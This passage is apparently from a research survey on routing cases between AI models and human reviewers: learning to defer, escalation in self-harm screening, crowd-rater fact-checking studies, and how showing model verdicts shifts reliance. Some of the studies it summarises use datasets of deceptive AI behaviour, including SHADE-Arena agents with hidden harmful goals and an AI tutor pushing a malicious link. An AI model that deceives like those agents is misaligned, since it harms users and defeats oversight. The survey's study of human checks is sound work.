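### Learning to defer

The rules above don't account for whether the person would do better than the model on a given case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a system on both the model's errors and the person's, an approach they called learning to defer.

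In their example, a model that is often wrong about non-pigmented melanoma should still answer if the doctor is even worse at spotting it.

The system learns two things from past cases: what to answer, and whether to answer or pass. Its training loss for each case is

(1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (person's loss + cost of passing)

where s is 1 if the system passes the case to a person and 0 if it doesn't. The older approach, rejection learning, charges a fixed amount for every pass. Madras and colleagues proved that this is the special case in which the person is equally good at everything. Because the loss counts the model's mistakes only on the cases it keeps, training can also make the model specialise in those.

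The experiments on learning to defer used simulated decision-makers, some of them biased against a group or unreliable on part of the data. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. A system that instead passes uncertain cases to a biased person can make outcomes worse for the group that person is biased against.

Training is harder than the formula suggests because counting mistakes gives a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, which an optimiser can't follow. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. The substitute that Madras and colleagues used can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag fixed this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) by treating deferral as one more option with its own penalty on each training case. They proved that minimising their substitute loss leads to the best rule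 as data grows. Later researchers found that this loss gave poorly calibrated estimates of the chance that the expert is right, and replaced it.

These methods assumed a single reviewer, or several who had all judged every training case. Real teams rarely have such records, because one person usually handles each case. The methods also set no firm limit on anyone's workload, so a rule could send everything to the best reviewer.

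Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, addressed both problems with a system called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. DeCCaF has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the chance that a transaction is fraudulent.
- A second model takes the details of a case and a reviewer's identity, and predicts whether that reviewer would be right. It needs only one past verdict per case, because it learns from the whole team's records together.
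- An optimiser assigns a batch of cases to reviewers or to the classifier, minimising the expected cost of errors within each person's limit.

The last part matters because choosing the best reviewer for one case at a time can waste a scarce skill. Suppose two reviewers have time for one case each, with these chances of being right:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
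| Case 2 | 90% | 50% |

If case 1 arrives first and goes to A, who is better at it than B, then B gets case 2 and the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.45. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises that number to 1.8.

Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the router, so it learns from all the cases. A classifier that specialised in the cases it normally keeps would do badly on the others, which it would have to answer whenever reviewers were ill or on holiday. The designer enters workload limits only when assigning cases, so a change of shift doesn't require retraining.

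In simulated fraud detection, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine fraud analysts were synthetic, and their errors depended on the features of each case. The experiment therefore supports the assignment method, but it can't show that real reviewers' mistakes are as predictable.

DeCCaF also learns from a fixed set of past cases, while newer methods learn as cases arrive. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates how well each person or model handles different kinds of task while keeping to long-run limits on their workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the work already done. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for sending a case to a person depends on how busy the experts are, so a case worth reviewing when the queue is short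 may not be worth reviewing when it is full.

A system that learns during use which cases to send to people receives human verdicts only on the cases it sends. If it wrongly rates a model as reliable on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases and never gets the evidence that would correct the error. Sending people a few cases at random prevents this.

### Sampling until a verdict settles

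A system can also estimate its uncertainty by running the same model on the same case many times. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a screening system that works this way and labels each text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate".

In each round, the system draws one sample from the model for every label still in contention, and updates its estimate of how often the model gives that label. Around each estimate it puts a margin of

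√( ln(4 · K · T² / δ) / (2T) )

where K is the number of labels, T is the number of samples drawn for that label and δ is the acceptable chance of error. It drops a label when the top of that label's range falls below the bottom of the leader's. If one label survives, that is the verdict. If the system reaches its sampling limit first, it escalates. A case can pass through three such stages, modelled on a front-line worker, a risk specialist and a legal reviewer, before it reaches a clinician.

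The margins are wide. With three labels and δ at 5%, the margin after 16 rounds is 0.59, so the system can't reach a verdict even if all the samples agree. Unanimous samples produce a verdict only after 24 rounds, or 72 calls to the model. This fits Karnam and Joshi's results. With limits of 10 or 50 calls per stage, the system escalated every text. With higher limits, it averaged about 80 to 90 calls per text and used nearly as many on easy texts as on hard ones.

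On 161 texts about suicide and self-harm, the system wrongly flagged 4 of the 42 safe texts it classified (9.5%), compared with 7 of 44 (15.9%) for a single call. One pass through the three stages, without repeated sampling, wrongly flagged 5. The evidence that repetition helps is therefore very weak, and repetition used 20 to 30 times as many calls as a small fixed vote.

Repeating the call did not reduce missed cases. The system labelled 28.3% of the unsafe texts as safe, the same share as a single call. On a second set of texts, from Reddit, every version that produced verdicts missed the same 5 of 50 posts from a forum about suicide. Karnam and Joshi attribute many of the misses to doubtful labels, and two of the five posts explicitly denied any suicidal intent. But more samples couldn't have corrected real errors, because a model can keep repeating the same wrong answer.

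### Telling reviewers why a case reached them

That process may send a text to a clinician for two very different reasons. The samples may have been too divided, or too few, for any label to win, or the model may have consistently returned "escalate", which its instructions reserve for cases that need a more specialised reviewer. Karnam and Joshi acknowledge that their system doesn't yet distinguish the two.

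The reviewer should treat these two kinds of cases differently. If the samples didn't settle, the reviewer has no verdict to confirm or overturn and should judge the text from scratch. If the model settled on "escalate", the reviewer should look for whatever calls for specialist knowledge. Bachar and colleagues divide the second kind further by having the model indicate whether a case is inconclusive because evidence is missing or because the policy doesn't cover it.

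| Reason for escalation | Job for the reviewer | Job for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling ended without a verdict | Judge the case from scratch | Check whether the sampling limit is too low |
| The model settled on "escalate" | Find what needs specialist knowledge | Check whether these cases have a common topic |
| Evidence is missing or unclear | Look for the missing context | Supply that context to the model in future |
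| The policy doesn't cover the case | Refer it to whoever sets the policy | Change the policy and the instructions |

The model's stated reason can be wrong. Costs rose for some models when Bachar and colleagues removed the two "inconclusive" labels from their error predictor, so the labels carry some information about errors. This doesn't show that a case labelled as a policy gap really is one, so reviewers need a way to correct the reason as well as the verdict.

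A failure to settle is easier to record reliably, because the system can log it without relying on the model's account of itself. The record can also reveal a fault in the settings. When Karnam and Joshi set the limit at 50 calls, all 161 texts in the first set would have gone to a clinician, because the limit was too low for the system to clear even the most harmless text. Without the recorded reason, the clinician would have seen 161 possible emergencies.

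## Experiments that combine human and model judgements

Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if people do better on those cases than the model. Three linked studies tested this with paid raters, and only the first found a clear gain. Rishub Jain helped lead all three, and many of the researchers on the second study also worked on the third. The studies therefore share methods and can't confirm one another as studies by separate teams could. The researchers also have a stake in the approach. *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces that Sampura Research's founders left Google DeepMind to start the nonprofit, which is devoted to this approach. If anything, their stake makes the two disappointing results more believable.

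### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as ground truth. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The model checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict among correctly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave that verdict.

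The 475 human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They could search the web, but the researchers had not selected them for skill in fact-checking. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

The researchers then kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the raters' majority verdict. The figures in the middle row follow from those in the other two rows.

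| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters' majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The 280 low-confidence sentences were only 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little high. But the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

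Majority verdicts use up a review budget quickly. In a later round of the study, single raters without help got 67.3% of the 280 sentences right. Suppose the 500 daily reviews in the running example went to answers on which the model and the reviewers were as accurate as in that round. One review per answer would raise accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, adding about 34 right answers a day. Taking the majority of five reviews would raise it by 10.8 points but cover only 100 answers, adding about 11. A team with more doubtful cases than reviews should therefore give each case one reviewer.

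### Evidence instead of verdicts

In that later round, Jain and colleagues divided new sessions among ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. The figure of "about 45%" is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row.

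| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but led raters to repeat many of its errors.

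Raters relied too much on the AI even though they saw an on-screen warning that its summary could mislead them and its verdicts could be wrong. Over-reliance persisted in a separate test in which the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Every form of help also made raters slower, so a team that budgets in hours would gain less from the quotations than it would expect from the accuracy figures.

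The researchers then collected enough ratings with quotations to take majority verdicts. These were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice probably explains some of the improvement.

A final round supports that explanation. By then, individual raters working without assistance had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. Routing still helped, and the combination reached 90.3% accuracy, but quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Quotations may therefore help inexperienced reviewers most, while verdicts can mislead experienced reviewers too.

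### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain would extend beyond fact-checking. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence. It got 98.3% right on one source, so the researchers excluded that source from the routing tests, leaving 1,586 questions. At least three of 420 Prolific raters answered each one. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the first study's problem of tuning and testing on the same data.

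The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the raters' majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions, over the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

| | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 390 | 266 |
| Model wrong | 85 | 211 |

Opportunity, the share of questions that only people got right, was 8.9% (85 questions), and override risk was 27.9% (266), so a perfect router would have scored 77.8%. The actual router sent people only 9 of those 85 questions. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%, well above the threshold. The best threshold the researchers could find with hindsight would have added only 0.6 points.

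On the mixed questions, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.81). But its confidence averaged 65% on the questions that only people got right and 52% on those that nobody did, so a router that starts with the least confident answers tends to send people questions they can't answer either.

On the three sets of possibly deceptive conversations, confidence predicted errors no better than chance. These sets made up 19% of the test questions but contained 28 of the 85 questions that only people answered correctly. One set, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents doing office work, some with a hidden harmful goal. People noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected details such as a wrong payment amount. A perfect router would have raised accuracy on that set from 57.8% to 79.7%, but the actual router did not improve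 it.

### Suggested answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on 191 of the questions on which the model was least confident, and measured the results on 122 of them. In one kind, top-2 assistance, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

About two-thirds of that improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on those rose by 17.4 points, while the 5.3-point rise on the others was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestions 61% of the time, and were right less often (22.0%) than those who rejected them (28.9%). Raters also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

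With majority verdicts, the improvement was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%. A perfect router would have scored 53.3% with the unassisted majority and 51.6% with the assisted one, so assistance raised human accuracy without raising the score a perfect router could reach.

In subtask delegation, the model splits a question into subtasks and answers them. It gives a person the subtasks on which its confidence is below 80%, then combines all the answers. The model split each question into about nine subtasks on average and gave a fifth of them to people. The table shows the number of correct answers. The raters' results are based on their majority verdicts.

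| Type of question | Questions | Unassisted raters | With delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find on the web | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Possible deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

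The numbers are small, but some of the causes are clear. Delegation suited factual questions that required several separate searches, because people could look up the facts the model was unsure of. On the long stories, people received almost none of the subtasks, so the model did nearly all the work. The science questions needed knowledge that the raters lacked. The unassisted score on these questions may also be too high, since the right answer was always listed first and raters chose the first option unusually often.

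When the model split up the tasks on possible deception, it lost the original question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and deter cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The paper's main text reports no change on these sets, but unassisted raters got 9 of the 17 right, and none were right with delegation.

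### Tasks closer to safety work

Shi and colleagues built a larger test from tasks that resemble supervising AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an assistant's message was deceptive. The researchers looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets, and 416 Prolific raters gave 35,613 judgements. Three raters answered each question without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The human answer was the most common answer among the three raters.

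Unassisted people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. With Sonnet, opportunity was 12.7% and override risk was 15.5%, so a perfect router would have scored 78.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash, opportunity was 13.2%, override risk was 14.2% and a perfect router would have scored 76.6%. There was more to gain than in the second study, but less than if people and models had made independent mistakes, which would have made the opportunity with Sonnet 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347).

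People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9% on the 3,163 test questions, compared with 79.1% for always choosing the better of Sonnet's and people's answers. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people.

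Routing captured very little of the possible gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each, they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions, but routing still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. That is a demanding comparison, because people were the better source on some datasets and the model on others. Across all the test questions, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people scored about 68%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain was statistically significant but less than a tenth of what a perfect router would have added.

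More elaborate routers did not do consistently better. Some estimated confidence from the internal activations of a smaller open-weight model. Another used a language model to read each question and decide who should answer, following rules based on patterns Xu and colleagues found. This router averaged about one point below the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier patterns evidently did not apply well to the new tasks.

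### Help that spreads the model's errors

Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of help to fix known problems. Raters now saw three suggested answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from just taking the first. In the new version of subtask delegation, Gemini had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. The table compares raters who had each kind of help with unassisted raters. For assisted raters, the opportunity figures are the model's error rate multiplied by human accuracy on its errors.

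| | Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Human accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |

Delegation made people two points more accurate on average, but it also removed about 40% of the cases in which a person could correct the model. A designer who judged delegation by average accuracy alone would adopt it without accounting for those lost corrections.

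In one example, an AI trading agent received tips about a merger, bought shares and then told its manager about the tips. Raters had to say whether its report was deceptive, and the correct answer was no. All three unassisted raters said no. Another three saw suggested answers, with an argument for yes (the report tried to hide the real reason for the trade) and one for no. All three said yes, with less confidence than the unassisted raters. The model was also wrong, but its confidence was low enough for a router to send the question to a person. That person would have corrected the error without the suggested answers but repeated it after seeing them.

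Offering alternatives rarely helped raters when the model's top answer was wrong. On the deception dataset that includes this question, when the top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one. Delegation left raters little to work out. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

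These comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers recruited raters for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without help, compared with 43 who used delegation. The suggested answers came from a version of Sonnet without web search, which helps explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points when people saw them. Data processing can also distort such comparisons. The researchers' software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers about cultures because of their format, but almost none of the answers with delegation. This error accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on those questions until the researchers fixed it.

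*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment in which 1,621 people worked either alone or with an AI that displayed its answer, confidence and explanation. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people working alone. On the questions it got right, they did better by 6 to 25 points, depending on the task. Overall, people with the AI did better on all three tasks than either people alone or the AI alone. They achieved 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by following the AI only when it was right.

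Showing people a model's answer can therefore be useful when they handle every case. It is less suitable after routing, because the system already accepts the model's answers on most of the cases where following them would help. Shi and colleagues found that routing removed most of the benefit of assistance on questions the model got right, but raters who had seen suggested answers still did 7.2 points worse on questions it got wrong.

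### Why fact-checking gained more

The first study succeeded because people were better than the AI on the cases the router sent them, by 71.3% to 60.5%. In the second study, the raters' majority scored slightly lower than the model on the low-confidence questions, by 35.2% to 37.7%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, most of them with older AI systems. Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when people were stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the first study, the AI was stronger overall, but its confidence identified cases on which people were stronger.

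Fact-checking suits this approach because an ordinary person can resolve many of the AI's doubts by searching the web. The later studies also included a set of such factual questions, which produced a large part of their small gains. In the second study, three of the four extra right answers came from this set. In the third, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on the set from 81.2% to 86.2%. The set made up 8% of the test questions but produced 12 of the 29 right answers that the rule added overall. With Gemini, the best gain on the set was 0.4 points. Gemini alone scored 89.2%, so people had fewer errors to correct.

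Confidence was also a weaker guide in the third study, with an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Low confidence didn't reliably mean that people knew better. When Sonnet's five attempts at a question about cultures did not all or nearly all agree, people alone were right in 33 cases and Sonnet alone in 17. In the same situation on a set of reasoning questions, Sonnet alone was right in 17 cases and people alone in 11.

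Confident errors never reached people. On unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right, and a router based on agreement left all 39 with Sonnet. Across the robot tasks and two deception datasets, that router and both versions of the router that reads the question all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those people could have made. On the other five datasets, the share missed by all three was only 3% to 4%.

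For some kinds of task, a designer may do better to send every case to a person instead of using a confidence score to choose which ones to send. Unassisted people got 84.7% of the robot test questions right, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet and 79.3% for the best router between the two. Giving people all 511 questions would have added about 33 right answers to Sonnet's total, more than the best router gained across all eight datasets. It would also have needed far more reviews, so it is practical only when such tasks are a small part of the work.

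The raters in all three studies were crowd workers. Specialists could probably have corrected more of the models' errors on the science questions, and might have been harder to mislead, so the opportunity figures may not apply to a team with expert reviewers. Such a team can measure its own figures by having reviewers answer a few hundred low-confidence cases with known answers, without seeing the model's verdict.

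## Showing reviewers the models' conflicting verdicts

Experiments give limited support for the idea that reviewers will look harder at a case when they see two checkers' conflicting verdicts and so cannot follow both. Seeing a conflict often makes people follow a model less, but they tend to do so whether the model is right or wrong.

A designer therefore has to judge any display by its rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance (rejecting a model's advice when it is correct). The balance between them depends on how many of the answers in the queue are right. If the checkers in the running example make independent mistakes, 500 disputed answers contain about 425 right answers and 75 wrong ones. Suppose a new display leads reviewers to catch another 10% of the wrong answers, but also to reject another 2% of the right ones. They would catch 7.5 more errors a day and reject 8.5 more right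 answers. In this queue, the checker that accepted the answer is right 85% of the time, even though one vote each way looks like even odds.

### Vote counts

The simplest display shows how many models support each verdict. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people used advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 yes-or-no predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, then answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

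Among the 260 people in the main study, those with three AIs did better than those with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%). Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people with five AIs did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

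| Task | Panel's votes | Kept a wrong answer when the majority was right | Gave up a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 10% | 79% |
| Income | 2–1 | 54% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 46% | 58% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 69% | 25% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 41% | 68% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 63% | 35% |

When one AI in a panel of three dissented, people were about half as likely to give up a right answer, but they kept many more wrong ones. Accuracy still rose after a 2–1 split on all three tasks. In panels of five, a lone dissenter had no significant effect on how often people gave up right answers. Accuracy in those panels rose after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split.

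Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the result for 3–2 splits to confusion and overload. Another possible reason is that such a narrow majority carries little information. If models are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, only the winning margin matters:

chance that the majority is right = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

where p is each model's accuracy and m is the margin in votes. With models that are right 70% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, but a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model. With correlated errors, a large majority is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

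Every participant who had several AIs saw how those AIs had voted, and the AIs probably disagreed more often on harder questions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a disagreement from the effect of facing a harder question.

### Showing agreement or hiding it

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) made that separation. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the car's specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

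| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice: hidden → shown | Overrode wrong advice: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

When people saw agreement, they followed the AI more, including when it was wrong. This raised accuracy by 3.8 points on those cars, but only because the AI was usually right. Seeing disagreement had almost no effect on people's decisions.

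Mishra and colleagues suggest several reasons. Participants may have treated two verdicts from the same model as independent confirmation, or followed the majority. When the verdicts conflicted, participants saw no explanation of what that meant for the AI's reliability. The verdict from the photographs also tended to favour the asking price, so participants may not have found its disagreement with the other verdict informative. In the groups that saw explanations, each explanation supported its own verdict and didn't address the conflict. The researchers also have no record of whether participants looked at the separate verdicts on each car.

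The experiment is a demanding test of disagreement as a warning, because the way the cars were selected removed any link between disagreement and error. Participants also never learned which of their decisions were right. In the running example, errors are more likely when the models disagree, and reviewers who know this might respond differently. Each row of the table includes only eight cars with wrong advice, so the override rates depend on few cases.

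Mishra and colleagues propose revealing the models' separate verdicts only when they conflict. This works in a queue made up entirely of disputes, but in a mixed queue, reviewers would soon work out that the models agreed on any case shown without verdicts. Hiding all verdicts until the reviewer has answered avoids this.

### Two verdicts side by side

When two checkers disagree, there is no majority to follow. The closest experiments are in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), where people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI advice came from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older language model, and was right on 15 of the 20. Some participants also saw a second opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, it came from another crowd worker, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the participant's group.

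Over-reliance fell in all three groups that saw second opinions, and fell most where the opinions disagreed with the AI most often. But under-reliance rose in all three, and accuracy did not change significantly. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, over-reliance had to fall three points for each one-point rise in under-reliance to keep accuracy level. In the running example's queue of disputes, the ratio would be nearly six to one.

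A second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants read that it came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than participants who saw none.

In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinions or could request them. Having the option still reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Among people who made at least one request, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. That comparison is weaker because people chose for themselves whether to request a second opinion.

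A second opinion that agreed with the AI made people rely on the AI more in the used-car study, but not in Lu and colleagues' first experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, since most people can judge a film review for themselves more easily than they can price a car.

The two studies on source labels give designers little reason to put names on the verdicts. One is Lu and colleagues' study. In the other, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs human names, faces and a conversational tone for another 88 people, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. Neither study tested the names of well-known models or the effect of showing each checker's past error rate. Error rates would at least give reviewers a reason to weigh one verdict more heavily.

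### A dissenting explanation beside the first

A display can also give the reasons for each verdict. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI advice again came from older models, which were simple even for 2023. The main model was a linear classifier, and the dissenting model was a small neural network. Each explanation highlighted the words in the review that supported that model's verdict.

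The two models disagreed on all 20 hotel reviews, which makes the task unusually close to a queue of disputed cases. The main model was wrong on eight of them. People who saw both models' verdicts and explanations relied on the main model's errors significantly less than people who saw only the main model's verdicts and explanations. They also relied on those errors less than people who saw evidence for and against from the main model alone, so it may matter that the opposing evidence comes from a separate model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

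That result is less favourable than it sounds. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, people would have rejected one correct prediction for every error they avoided by following the main model less. With about 45 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy. Because nobody saw the dissenting verdict without its explanation, the benefit may have come from the verdict alone. Longer arguments, where a model tries to persuade the reviewer or responds to an opponent, raise further problems.

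### Answering before seeing a verdict

Another option is to withhold every verdict until the reviewer has answered. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people assessing pathology images moved from their own estimate towards an AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.51, and people moved towards the AI whether its advice would improve or worsen their estimate.

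*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice: having them answer before seeing it, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and showing it only when they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The advice came from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

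When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation picked its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, against 48% in the three slower designs. The slower designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI picked it 49% of the time. Over all questions, accuracy barely changed, from 56% with immediate advice to 57% with the slower designs. Those figures imply that when the AI was right, the slower designs lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67%. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

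Specialists show a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The table shows their accuracy on the findings with the most reliable ground truth.

| | Verdicts shown at once | Diagnosis first |
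|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Those who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, 65 of them towards the AI. Even when their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's, they revised it only about 5% of the time. Reviewers who answer first are therefore better protected from wrong advice but make little use of correct advice, much as the breast-screening arbitrators in London overruled many of the AI's correct recalls. Diagnosing first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

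Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, also found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before judging. Participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one of the three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. The experiments mainly tested wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about the harm from withholding correct advice.

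Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *From Tool to Teammate* that doctors did no better overall when they made their own assessment before consulting an AI. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after their own assessment. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were well above the 75% they achieved with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea.

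Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the same conversation where GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently. The transcripts suggested their answers influenced its analysis. A designer can prevent such influence by recording the checkers' verdicts before the reviewer begins.

Having the reviewer answer before seeing the models' verdicts is a good choice when the designer needs an independent judgement. In a queue of disputes, that judgement can decide between the checkers even if the reviewer never changes it after seeing the verdicts. When the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, hiding its advice may cause more errors than it prevents.

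### One disputed case, shown two ways

Suppose a customer in the running example asks, "My kettle arrived on 5 March. Can I return it on 2 April?" The order date on file is 1 March. The generator answers that the 30-day return period ended on 31 March. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, so the deadline is 4 April and the answer is wrong. Checker A accepts it with 92% confidence, and Checker B rejects it with 71% confidence.

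| | Verdicts first | Reviewer first |
|---|---|---|
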